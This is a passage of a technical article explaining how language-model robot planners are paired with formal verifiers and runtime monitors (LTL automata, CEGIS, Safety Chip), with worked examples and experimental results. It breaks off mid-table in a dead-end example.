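# Counterexample-guided re-prompting: repairing robot plans that violate formal constraints

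## How a robot plan is checked, rejected and sent back to the language model

Counterexample-guided re-prompting is a method for getting a language model to write robot plans that obey formal rules. The model proposes a plan, and a program called the verifier tests it against rules such as "do not enter the lab before sanitising". If the plan fails, the next prompt includes an account of the failure, and the model tries again. This account is often a counterexample, a concrete trace or state in which the plan breaks a rule. The cycle of testing and re-prompting is called the repair loop. In the basic version, the robot does not move until the verifier has accepted a whole plan.

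The method pairs a language model with a verifier. The language model turns a loose instruction into a sequence of steps without anyone having to write out a planning problem by hand, but some of the steps are wrong, and a wrong plan reads as fluently as a right one. The verifier needs someone to supply exact rules and an exact description of the world, but its verdict does not depend on how plausible the plan sounds. Engineers have long used verifiers on hardware and software. One technique, model checking, automatically searches a model of a system for runs that break a rule. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) note in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* that these runs, called counterexample traces, were considered a major advantage of model checking from its earliest successes.

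How useful the pairing is for robots depends on how often the loop produces an accepted plan, whether the model corrects the choice that made the plan fail or only the step the verifier flagged, and what happens when no plan is accepted.

### From a plan to a trace

A plan is the sequence of actions that the model proposes. For a robot that has to carry a sample from storage to a lab, the plan might be to go to storage, pick up the sample, enter the lab, sanitise, and deliver the sample. To check the plan, the verifier determines what would be true at each step if the robot carried it out. It uses atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as `in_lab` or `holding` that are either true or false at each step. A state assigns true or false to each proposition, and a trace is the sequence of states from the start of the plan to its end. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations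 for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, write a finite trace as π = π₀π₁…πₙ₋₁, where each πᵢ is the set of propositions that are true at step i, and all other propositions are false.

Getting from the plan to the trace takes a world model, which fixes what each action changes and when it is possible. Suppose that the robot carries its own sanitiser and can use it anywhere, that it stays sanitised afterwards, and that delivery works only inside the lab with the sample in the gripper. Then the plan above produces this trace:

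| Step | Action | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none of the propositions |
| 1 | go to storage | none of the propositions |
| 2 | pick up the sample | `holding` |
| 3 | enter the lab | `holding`, `in_lab` |
| 4 | sanitise | `holding`, `in_lab`, `sanitise`, `sanitised` |
| 5 | deliver | `in_lab`, `sanitised`, `delivered` |

Note that `sanitise` marks the action and is true only at the step where it happens, while `sanitised` is the lasting result.

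Mistakes are easy to make in this translation. A command like "go to the lab" names a destination but leaves out the regions that the robot crosses on the way. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested such commands by running 14 plans from SPINE, a planner that works from natural-language instructions, through an existing verifier, RoboGuard, with a rule against entering a construction area. Five of the checks ended in a formatting error without a verdict. Of the other nine plans, the verifier accepted two whose only route to the lab ran through the construction area. When Das and colleagues expanded each command into the regions on its route, the same verifier with the same rule rejected both.

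### Rules as formulas, and formulas as automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The rules in this example need three of them:

- `G φ` ("always"): φ holds at every step from now on.
- `F φ` ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- `φ U ψ` ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

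The last operator, `U`, is the basic one. In the finite-trace version that Fionda and colleagues use, `φ U ψ` holds at step i exactly when ψ holds at some step k, with i ≤ k < n, and φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j < k. `F φ` is shorthand for `true U φ`, and `G φ` is shorthand for `¬F¬φ`.

The lab robot has two rules. The first, `¬in_lab U sanitised`, keeps it out of the lab until it has sanitised. The second, `G(sanitise → ¬holding)`, forbids sanitising with something in the gripper, because the spray would spoil the sample. The goal is also a formula, `F delivered`. Household rules often have the same form as the first rule. For example, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translate a ban on picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge into "not holding the pie, until the fish is in".

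The formula `¬in_lab U sanitised` is stricter than the English sentence "do not enter the lab before sanitising". A robot that never leaves its charging dock obeys the sentence but violates the formula, because "until" in LTL requires its second condition, `sanitised`, to become true at some point. Logicians call this the strong until, and the version without that requirement the weak until. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) defines a related operator, release, which also covers the case where the awaited event never happens. The choice of operator determines whether a verifier accepts a plan that does nothing.

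To test a trace, a verifier can compile the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one state at a time. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives the standard result: for a formula over finite traces there is a deterministic finite automaton with a set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that maps the current automaton state and the next trace state to a new automaton state, and a set F of accepting states, and it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. (This F has nothing to do with the operator.)

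Three automaton states are enough for the first lab rule. The machine starts in "waiting". If it reads a trace state with `sanitised` true, it moves to "cleared" and stays there. If it reads one with `in_lab` true and `sanitised` false, it moves to "broken" and stays there. Otherwise it stays in "waiting". On the trace in the table, it stays in "waiting" for steps 0, 1 and 2 and moves to "broken" at step 3, when the robot enters the lab. Step 3 is therefore the flagged step, which is the step at which the verifier reports that the plan breaks a rule. The second rule needs only two states, and its machine moves to "broken" when it reads `sanitise` and `holding` together.

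Only "cleared" is an accepting state for the first rule, so a plan that ends while the automaton is still waiting fails. An unfinished plan need not fail, because it may still reach "cleared". Yang and colleagues therefore use two conditions. While the robot still has steps to take, the current automaton state must have some path to an accepting state. Once the model declares the task done, the current state must itself be accepting.

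Some tools instead use Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept a trace if its run passes through accepting states infinitely often. Spot, a software library that *As You Wish* (2026) discusses for checking language-model mission plans in agriculture, represents LTL formulas this way. For a plan with a last step, an automaton that reads finite traces is easier to picture.

A plan with branches, or with a command that leaves the route open, has more than one possible trace, and the verifier has to check them all. Das and colleagues search through combinations of the robot's location, the automaton state and the number of the action in progress. There are at most |V|·|Q|·(m+1) combinations for |V| locations, |Q| automaton states and m actions. If the search reaches a combination that breaks a rule, the route that led there is the counterexample.

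Such a search can find violations that are hard to see in the plan itself. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), a language model wrote a short program for fetching a backpack from a lounge, under the rule `G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask)`, which lets the robot ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are there. The verifier returned "¬backpack ∧ ask", meaning that the robot could ask for help when the backpack was not there. This happens if somebody takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person without checking whether the backpack is still in the room.

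### The loop and its exits

With a verifier in hand, the repair loop is short:

```
plan   ← model(task, rules)
rounds ← 0
repeat:
    verdict, evidence ← verifier(plan, rules, goal, world_model)
    if verdict = accepted:    return plan       # exit 1: convergence
    if verdict = infeasible:  return no_plan    # exit 2: no plan can work
    if rounds = budget:       return no_plan    # exit 3: budget spent
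    rounds ← rounds + 1
    plan   ← model(task, rules, plan, evidence)
```

A round is one new attempt after a rejection, and the budget is the maximum number of rounds. The loop converges if it reaches an accepted plan within the budget. Without a budget, the loop might run forever. Comparable loops in program synthesis are guaranteed to stop under certain conditions, but a language model may not meet those conditions. If the verifier ends in an error, as RoboGuard did on five plans, it has not accepted the plan, so a cautious implementation treats the error as a rejection.

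If the last line omits the old plan and the evidence, the result is a fresh retry, in which the model gets the original question again with no information about what was wrong. Fresh retries are the natural baseline for any claim about feedback. If a loop with feedback converges no more often than fresh retries on the same budget, the feedback has not helped.

Exit 2 is for infeasible tasks, where no plan satisfies all the rules in the given world model. Many verifiers cannot take this exit because they only test the plan they are given. This may be partly because checking feasibility can take much more computation. A deterministic automaton checks one trace in a single pass, whereas deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, as Fionda and colleagues note, and still NP-complete when the trace length is limited. No known method for either version of the problem stays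 fast in the worst case. Without exit 2, the system cannot tell an infeasible task from a hard one before the budget runs out.

A system can handle exit 3 in several ways. One is described in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for software agents that call tools, such as airline booking tools, and have no robot body. Its planner has a fixed number of retries to repair a plan. If some rules still lack a proof after that, the agent goes ahead with the strongest partly verified plan, and a monitor enforces the rules during execution. Before each tool call, the monitor adds the call to the record of what has happened so far, checks the rules, and blocks the call if it would break one. He and colleagues report no violations on 207 tasks with four language models.

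### What the verifier sends back

The "evidence" in the pseudocode can take several forms. The least informative is a bare rejection, from which the model learns only that this plan failed. The verifier can also return the first failing step, such as "step 3, enter the lab", and the rule that the step breaks. If all the rules have been joined into one long formula, it can return the subformula that fails. Yang and colleagues collect the rules in English, the blocked action, and the truth values of the propositions before and after that action, then have a language model explain the violation in a sentence. The automaton alone determines whether there was a violation, so an unclear explanation can mislead the planner but cannot let an unsafe action through.

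A full violating trace contains the most detail, but how much of it is new information depends on the plan. The backpack program has many possible runs, and the trace shows one that the language model may well not have accounted for. For a straight list of five actions, the trace contains little that the language model could not have worked out from the plan and the world model, though it may not actually do so.

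Some verifiers also report failures unrelated to the temporal rules. SOTERIA checks that each tool call satisfies the tool's preconditions and that the plan cannot get stuck at a point where none of its branches applies. In the lab example, delivering outside the lab would fail a precondition.

The checker can also find that the rules conflict, which is a problem with the task rather than with any particular plan. Suppose someone adds a third rule, `G ¬sanitised`, which says that `sanitised` must never be true, because the sanitiser is under recall. The first rule requires `sanitised` to become true at some point, so no trace satisfies both. These two rules form an unsatisfiable core, a set of conflicting rules in which removing any one would end the conflict. The rule about the gripper is not part of it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey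 of robot manipulation, warn that software which turns several plain-language safety rules into rigid formulas can make them mutually exclusive. If the model receives only "step 3 fails" in such a case, it will keep rearranging steps even though no order can satisfy the rules.

### The flagged step and the cause

The plan for the lab robot fails at step 3. Here is what becomes of it under the obvious revisions:

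| Plan | `¬in_lab U sanitised` | `G(sanitise → ¬holding)` | `F delivered` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: storage, pick up, enter lab, sanitise, deliver | broken at step 3 | broken at step 4 | holds |
| Swap the third and fourth steps: storage, pick up, sanitise, enter lab, deliver | holds | broken at step 3 | holds |
| Delete the lab step: storage, pick up, sanitise, deliver | holds | broken at step 3 | fails |
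| Delete the lab and sanitising steps: storage, pick up, deliver | fails at the end (holds with weak until) | holds | fails |
| Sanitise before the pick-up: storage, sanitise, pick up, enter lab, deliver | holds | holds | holds |

The original plan breaks both rules, but a verifier that stops at the first failure reports only the entry into the lab. Given only that report, the natural fix is the swap, which satisfies the first rule. In the next round, the verifier flags the sanitising step because the robot is now holding the sample while it sprays. If the model moves that step back, it restores the original plan. A model that only moves the flagged step can alternate between these two plans until the budget runs out.

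The simplest way to clear the flag is to delete the lab step, but then the robot never enters the lab and cannot make the delivery. This plan still breaks the gripper rule. Deleting the sanitising step as well makes that rule hold, but only because the rule applies only when the robot sanitises, and now it never does. Kim and colleagues discuss this as vacuous satisfaction. With the weak until, the first rule would also hold, and a verifier that checked the two rules but not the goal or the preconditions would accept a plan that achieves nothing. This is why the verifier's arguments, listed above, include the goal.

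The only revision in the table that works moves the sanitising ahead of the pick-up. The cause of the violation is therefore the decision at step 2 to pick up the sample before sanitising, since that is the choice that must change for the robot to finish the task within the rules. Step 2 breaks no rule when the robot takes it, and neither automaton registers a violation there. If the robot has no action for putting the sample down, the state after step 2 is a dead end, meaning that permitted steps led to it but the robot cannot reach the goal from it without breaking a rule. If the robot can put the sample down, a clumsier repair is to put it down, sanitise and pick it up again. Yang and colleagues require that the automaton still have a path to acceptance, but this condition does not catch the dead end, because the path exists in the formula even though the robot has no actions that would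 follow it.

He and colleagues give a simpler example from airline bookings. A plan looks up a reservation, checks that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. The policy also requires a check that the passenger has not flown yet. The cancellation call violates the policy, but the repair is to insert the missing check before it.

It would help if the verifier itself could identify the cause. Formal methods researchers have defined what it means for something to cause a trace to fail. Their work began with a complaint, repeated by Baier and colleagues, that a counterexample shows that a rule fails but gives only a basic understanding of why. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes a tool for hardware engineers that puts red dots on the signal values responsible for a failure. Fionda and colleagues distinguish sufficient reasons from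 contrastive explanations. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts in the trace that makes the violation unavoidable whatever else changes, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose change would allow the formula to hold.

The set of facts that causes a violation can differ in size from a minimal set of changes that repairs it. In one of their examples, a delivery robot must charge immediately after a low-battery signal and must eventually serve every request. In a two-step trace that ends with the signal, the signal alone is enough to violate the specification, but one of the minimal repairs requires three changes.

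Under these definitions, the sufficient reason for breaking the first lab rule consists of five facts: the robot is in the lab at step 3, and it is unsanitised at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. Changing any one of them satisfies the rule. The pick-up is not among them because `holding` does not occur in that rule, so the gripper cannot be part of any explanation of the rule's failure. The definitions also cover every trace of the same length, including some that the robot could never produce, such as one where it is sanitised at step 1 but not at step 2. *Why does it fail?* (2026) divides methods for explaining counterexamples by whether they use a model of the domain, and that division matters a good deal for robot plans. The pick-up only shows up as the cause when the verifier or the language model considers both rules, the goal and the robot's abilities together. Most verifier feedback leaves the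 language model to do this.

### What acceptance guarantees

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks one of the supplied rules in the supplied world model. If the verifier is sound and the robot executes only accepted plans, every plan it executes satisfies the rules in that world model, however poorly the language model plans. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, illustrate this with an experiment by Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati in Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks. A symbolic validator accepts only valid plans, however many invalid ones GPT-4 writes. When GPT-4 checked the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so a second language model call is no substitute for the validator.

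The guarantee depends on how complete and accurate the rules and the world model are. Kim and colleagues point out that a plan can pass verification because the propositions are incomplete or the perception data is out of date, and Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the truth value of every proposition is correct. For example, if the camera data shows an empty gripper while the robot is holding the sample, the verifier will approve the spray.

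The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the loop will ever accept a plan, since a loop that rejected every plan would still satisfy it. In the Blocksworld experiment, GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After the loop with the validator, 88 problems had valid plans and the other 12 still had none.

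## Why counterexample loops terminate in program synthesis but may not with a language model

Program synthesis software searches for a program that meets a specification. One method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), uses a loop much like the repair loop and is guaranteed to produce a result if the set of possible programs is finite. The loop in language-model planners is borrowed from CEGIS but lacks this guarantee.

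### Eliminating candidates

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) described the first version of the method. A programmer writes a program with holes in it, and the computer fills the holes so that the program matches a simpler reference program on every input. One satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, fills the holes, and a second solver looks for an input on which the result is wrong. The name CEGIS dates from 2008, when *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík) extended the method to concurrent programs.

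The loop has three steps:

1. The solver proposes a candidate that works on every counterexample collected so far. If no such candidate exists, the problem has no solution and the loop stops.
2. The verifier looks for an input on which the candidate fails. If there is none, the candidate is correct and the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, that input joins the collection as a new counterexample, and the loop returns to step 1.

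The collected counterexamples are part of the formula the solver must satisfy. Each one therefore rules out the rejected program and, as Solar-Lezama (2018) explains in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, every other program that would have failed on the same input.

Suppose, for example, that the lab robot always delivers last, and the only open choice is the order of three earlier jobs: picking up the sample from storage (P), sanitising (S) and entering the lab (E). That gives six candidate plans. A plan without branches takes no input, so a broken requirement takes the place of the failing input. Once the verifier has reported a broken requirement, every later candidate must satisfy that requirement.

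| Attempt | Proposal | Verifier's report | New constraint | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, E, S | in the lab unsanitised | S before E | PSE, SPE, SEP |
| 2 | P, S, E | sanitising while holding the sample | S before P | SPE, SEP |
| 3 | S, E, P | delivering outside the lab | P before E | SPE |
| 4 | S, P, E | accepted | | |

Unlike a language model that only moves the flagged step, the solver cannot go back from the second proposal to the first, because the first violates the constraint that S comes before E. That constraint also ruled out two candidates the solver had never proposed.

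Let Cᵢ be the set of candidates that remain after i counterexamples. The solver picks its next proposal from Cᵢ. If the verifier rejects it, the new counterexample removes at least that proposal, so |Cᵢ₊₁| ≤ |Cᵢ| − 1. A correct candidate works on every input, so no counterexample removes it. After at most |C₀| proposals, the loop has either found a correct candidate or emptied the set. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) gives this argument for formulas with finitely many true-or-false variables, and adds that the number of possible counterexamples is also finite.

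An empty candidate set also proves that the task is infeasible. The algorithm in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (2026) returns "None" when it has exhausted its candidates. CEGIS can therefore reach exit 2 of the repair loop without a separate feasibility check.

The loop can still take impractically long to terminate. Solar-Lezama's example is the sketch `x != y + ??`, which asks for a constant c such that x ≠ y + c for all x and y. No such constant exists, but each counterexample eliminates only one value, x − y. With 32-bit numbers, the solver would need about 4.3 billion counterexamples before it could report failure.

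If the set of candidates is infinite, the loop may never terminate. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) proves that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample succeeds on exactly the same candidate sets as one that returns arbitrary counterexamples. For finite sets, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) gives the teaching dimension as a lower bound on the number of counterexamples the loop needs. The teaching dimension is roughly the number of well-chosen examples a teacher would need to single out the right program. Limiting the length of robot plans avoids the infinite case by making the set of candidates finite.

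### A language model as the proposer

*Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2023) kept the CEGIS loop but used a language model to propose the candidates. The tasks came from Blocksworld, and the verifier was Z3, a solver that handles functions and arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. The paper tested six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Davinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada. The prompt contained two worked examples. After a rejection, it also contained either the failed plan, labelled invalid, or the shortest opening part of the plan that made success impossible.

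The method also uses a language model to translate English descriptions of the actions into Z3 constraints, so the verifier itself may contain errors. Read literally, the pick-up constraint printed in the appendix requires every block on the table to stay there, including the one the robot picks up. No pick-up could satisfy it, so the experiments presumably used a corrected version. An error that made the constraints too loose, such as a missing condition, would be more dangerous because Z3 would then accept bad plans.

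In one six-block problem, b4 starts on b1, which is on b6, while b2 is on b3 and b5 stands alone. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4. The fifth step of the model's first plan was "pick-up b2", which works only for a block on the table. Z3 returned the first five steps, and the new prompt stated that any plan beginning with them was incorrect. The model's next plan unstacked b2 from b3, put it on the table, and then reached the goal.

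This repair removed both the flagged error and a later one. In the first plan, step 6 put b2 back on b3, so step 10, which stacked b5 on b3, would also have failed. Just replacing "pick-up" with "unstack" at step 5 would have cleared the flag but left the later error in place. However, this is one example that Jha and colleagues chose for illustration, and a fresh retry might have produced the same plan.

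A solver would rule out far more plans if the feedback banned the five-step opening rather than just the failed plan. Six blocks allow 72 different instructions, so banning the opening removes 72⁷ twelve-step plans, or about ten trillion, while banning the failed plan removes one. A language model receives either ban as a few more lines of text, and Jha and colleagues do not report separate results for the two.

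They ran 20 random problems at each size, and the numbers solved were:

| Model | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 6 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 | not reported |

None of the other four models solved more than 2 of the 20 three-block problems. It is unclear whether these counts cover first attempts or the whole loop. The paper describes a loop that continues until Z3 accepts a plan, so counts for the whole loop should all be 20 unless it had an unstated budget. Separate charts plot the number of attempts per problem on a scale that ends at ten. The paper does not compare the loop with fresh retries, so we cannot tell from the results how much the counterexamples contributed. All six models are now several generations old.

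### Influence without exclusion

Jha and colleagues write that counterexamples in the prompt steer the model away from wrong answers and "eventually" drive it to a correct one. They offer no proof, and the proof for CEGIS doesn't apply because it requires every proposal to come from Cᵢ, the set of candidates that agree with all the counterexamples so far. A language model draws its plan from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt. A counterexample may change that distribution a great deal, but it normally leaves the rejected plan, and others with the same fault, some chance of appearing, so the set of possible proposals need not shrink.

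The loop can run forever. If the prompt contains only the latest plan and its error, and the model always picks the most probable next word, the same prompt always produces the same answer. Once the model returns to an earlier plan, it will repeat the same cycle endlessly. Keeping the whole history in the prompt makes each prompt different, but the model can still repeat a plan, and the history eventually becomes too long for the model to take in.

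An ordinary program around the model could store the old counterexamples and discard any plan that repeats one of the errors. This would save calls to the verifier, but the model might keep producing plans that the program discards. A more thorough remedy is to leave the search to a conventional algorithm and use the model to guide it. *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, by Li, Parsert and Polgreen, did this with GPT-3.5 and a synthesiser that enumerates candidate programs. On problems from a program-synthesis competition, GPT-3.5 alone did much worse than the best conventional tools, but the combination outperformed GPT-3.5 alone, the enumerative synthesiser alone and the competition's winner.

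*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) builds a loop around a different fallible proposer, a sampling-based planner, for systems such as robots that observe only part of their surroundings. The planner suggests what to do after a given history of observations and actions. A learning algorithm turns these suggestions into a controller with finitely many internal states, and a model checker tests the controller. When the test fails, the algorithm looks in the violating traces for a point where the controller departs from the planner's advice, and it must then correct the controller there. The learning algorithm therefore enforces each correction, but the paper's proof that the loop ends with a correct controller still assumes that the planner's own policy is correct and needs only finite memory.

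A language-model loop can have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance ε > 0 of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts, then the chance of having no accepted plan after k attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. This tends to zero as k grows, so the loop eventually succeeds with probability 1. The same is true of a model that receives no feedback but meets the same condition, so eventual success is not evidence that the counterexamples helped.

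### What fresh retries achieve

Fresh retries, the baseline for feedback, can achieve a lot on their own. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.4 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A repair loop limited to four rounds also gets five attempts, so it must succeed more than 92% of the time on such a task to do better than plain retrying. In principle, retrying alone could therefore explain GPT-4's improvement from 40 to 88 solved problems in the Blocksworld experiment described earlier. Later experiments varied the error messages to test this.

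The formula applies to one task at a time. Applying it to the average success rate over a set of tasks usually gives the wrong answer, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.8 per attempt and can never solve the other half. The average is still 0.4. After five attempts, the model will almost certainly have solved every task in the first half, and it will have solved none in the second:

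0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁵) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 50%.

The table compares three sets of tasks with the same average. In the third set, p varies continuously from task to task and is close to 0 for many tasks and close to 1 for many others (a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0.75).

| Attempts | Every task p = 0.4 | Half p = 0.8, half p = 0 | Continuous spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 53% |
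| 3 | 78% | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 92% | 50% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 77% |
| 20 | >99% | 50% | 84% |

The half-and-half curve is almost flat after the second attempt. Of every 100 tasks, 60 remain after the first attempt, and only 10 of those are solvable. The success rate therefore drops from 40% on the first attempt to 13% on the second (8 out of 60), even though the model is as good as before at each task. In a repair loop, the same drop could easily look as if the model had stopped responding to feedback.

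The continuous spread keeps improving, but slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the reason: if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like pᵅ⁻¹, the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k⁻ᵅ, not exponentially. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts (*When More Sampling Hurts*, 2026), or four times as many for α = 0.5. In the table, the unsolved share falls from 32% after 5 attempts to 16% after 20. Easier tasks hardly affect this part of the curve, since a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference at large k (*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, 2025).

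Measured curves have a similar slow rise. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled many answers per problem without feedback. A power law for the logarithm of the share of problems solved fitted most, but not all, of the tasks and models.

A fair baseline therefore comes from running fresh retries on the same tasks, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. Putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates how many tasks fresh retries solve whenever difficulty varies. On the half-and-half set, a repair loop that solved 60% of the tasks in five attempts would seem worse than fresh retries, for which the formula predicts 92%, even though the loop would have solved tasks that no number of fresh retries could.

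## Safety Chip: blocking one unsafe action and asking for another

The repair loop can also run inside a plan, one action at a time. In Safety Chip, which Yang and colleagues presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, the language model proposes only the next action. A monitor checks that action against the rules, and if the action would break a rule, the model must propose another. Actions the monitor has already permitted stay in the plan.

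### From an English ban to a blocked action

A human designer writes the rules in English. One of the paper's examples is "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". A language model first picks out the phrases that name things: pie, fish and fridge. The system matches each phrase to an object in the robot's database by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The model then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, and the system puts the objects back. The result is:

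`¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)`

The formula refers to a freezer instead of the fridge. Errors like this are a good reason for the next step, in which an expert checks every formula. The system then joins the formulas with "and" and compiles them into a single automaton.

Suppose the task is to put the pie on the table, and the salmon is still on the counter. The model's first action, "walk to pie", changes neither proposition in the rule, so the monitor permits it. The next proposal is "grab pie". Before the robot moves, the monitor works out what the action would change:

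| | `is_grabbed(pie)` | `is_in(salmon, freezer)` | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before "grab pie" | false | false | waiting |
| After "grab pie" | true | false | broken |

The monitor masks the action, which means it discards the proposal so that the robot never carries it out. Masking alone gives the planner no new information, so Yang and colleagues expect it to choose something similar again. They therefore have a language model explain the violation in a sentence. This sentence goes into the planner's prompt as an error message, followed by "The correct plan would be:" and the number of the blocked step.

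The planner might now write "walk to salmon". The earlier walk to the pie stays in the history, although it was useless. Once the salmon is in the freezer, the automaton moves to "cleared" and the monitor permits "grab pie".

The planner does not see the rules at the start. It only learns about a rule when it tries to break it. In one run on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the task was to take a book from a bedside table to a bookshelf under ten rules, and the monitor blocked four proposals:

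| Blocked proposal | Reason | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| walk to the bedside table | the robot must visit the bookshelf first | went to the bookshelf |
| grab the book | the coffee machine must be on first | went to the coffee machine, touched it and came back |
| stop | the robot still had to visit the television and put mail on the office table | did both |
| stop | the robot had been in the hallway, so it had to visit the statue | went to the statue |

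The last two rules require something to happen "eventually", so the robot cannot break them until it tries to stop. All four repairs worked on the first attempt, but the second, which concerned the coffee machine, came only after the robot had reached the bedside table, so the robot had to make the trip twice.

### Success and safety in the experiments

The main experiments used GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) in VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks. Each of the 20 tasks, such as putting salmon in the fridge, had up to five rules. In the Four Room set, the rules concerned only the order and number of visits to four rooms. The Mobile Manipulation set added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it, and its environments contained an average of 105 objects. Every prompt included a worked example with the correct action sequence for the same goal, so the model mainly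 had to adapt a known plan to the rules.

The base model in the table knew nothing of the rules. A second baseline had them in its prompt but no monitor.

| Planner | Four Room: success | Four Room: safe | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
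| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

"Success" means the robot reached the goal, whether or not it broke a rule on the way. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 reached every goal in the Four Room set but broke a rule in 44% of the runs.

The 100% safety rate follows almost directly from the design, because the same automaton both defines violations and blocks them, and the simulator supplies the true state. The model still reached 98% of the goals, which is more informative because it shows that blocking unsafe actions did little to reduce success. Without the expert check, mistranslated rules reduced both safety and success.

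The researchers ran the trials on Spot in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks, and gave the robot two tasks with up to ten rules each. They ran each task twice at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the model's answers. Safety Chip succeeded in 98% of the runs and was safe in all of them. When the rules were only in the prompt, the model also succeeded in 98% of runs but was safe in 34%, and in none of the runs with more than five rules. Code as Policies, a method in which the model writes a Python program for the robot, succeeded in 53% of runs and was safe in 55%. It was at a disadvantage because only the other two planners had a checker that ruled out physically impossible actions.

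### What happens after a block

These results are for whole runs and give little information about recovery from a single block. Yang and colleagues don't report how many actions the monitor blocked, how often the next proposal was acceptable, or how many extra steps the repairs added. They also don't state a limit on attempts at one step. They didn't test masking without the explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanation helps. It probably does at temperature zero, where an unchanged prompt would tend to produce the same blocked action.

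Recovery can fail. In a workshop version of the paper with five tasks, Yang and colleagues write that the system fails only when the model never produces a safe action, because of faulty reasoning or a poor explanation. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning tests for language models, cites other work that found a similar problem. In more than 30% of failed plans, the model kept repeating an action after being told it was invalid.

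*CAPE*, a forerunner of Safety Chip by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, did count recoveries. It re-prompted a model when an action's preconditions failed, for example when the robot tried to walk while sitting down. It counted an error as resolved if the plan got past the failed step before the next error. With three worked corrections in the prompt and an explicit cause for each error, models from OpenAI's older davinci-instruct line resolved 396 errors and left 225 unresolved in VirtualHome. This was the only version that resolved more errors than it left unresolved. It needed 0.89 corrections per plan, compared with 7.67 for a baseline that tried alternative actions without feedback.

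### Permitted steps that lead to a dead end

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) raises a different objection to Safety Chip: it keeps every permitted step, and those steps may lead the robot into a dead end. SafePilot has the model rewrite the whole plan instead.

A standard example of a dead end comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) notes that a box pushed into a corner can never move again, so the puzzle is lost. Household robots can usually walk back and try something else, but the rules may limit how often they can do so.

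The book delivery makes a good test case with just two of its ten rules: the coffee machine must be on before the robot picks up the book, and the robot may visit the hallway at most three times. Suppose that the robot, the bookshelf and the coffee machine are on one side of the hallway, and the bedside table with the book is on the other. Each crossing counts as a visit. If the robot switches on the machine first, it needs only two crossings. A planner that doesn't know the rules may well start with the book:

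| Proposal | Monitor | Crossings used | Crossings still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 2 |
| walk to the bedside table | permits | 1 | 3 |
| grab the book | blocks: machine is off | 1 | 3 |
| walk to the coffee machine | permits | 2 | 2 |
| switch it on | permits | 2 | 2 |
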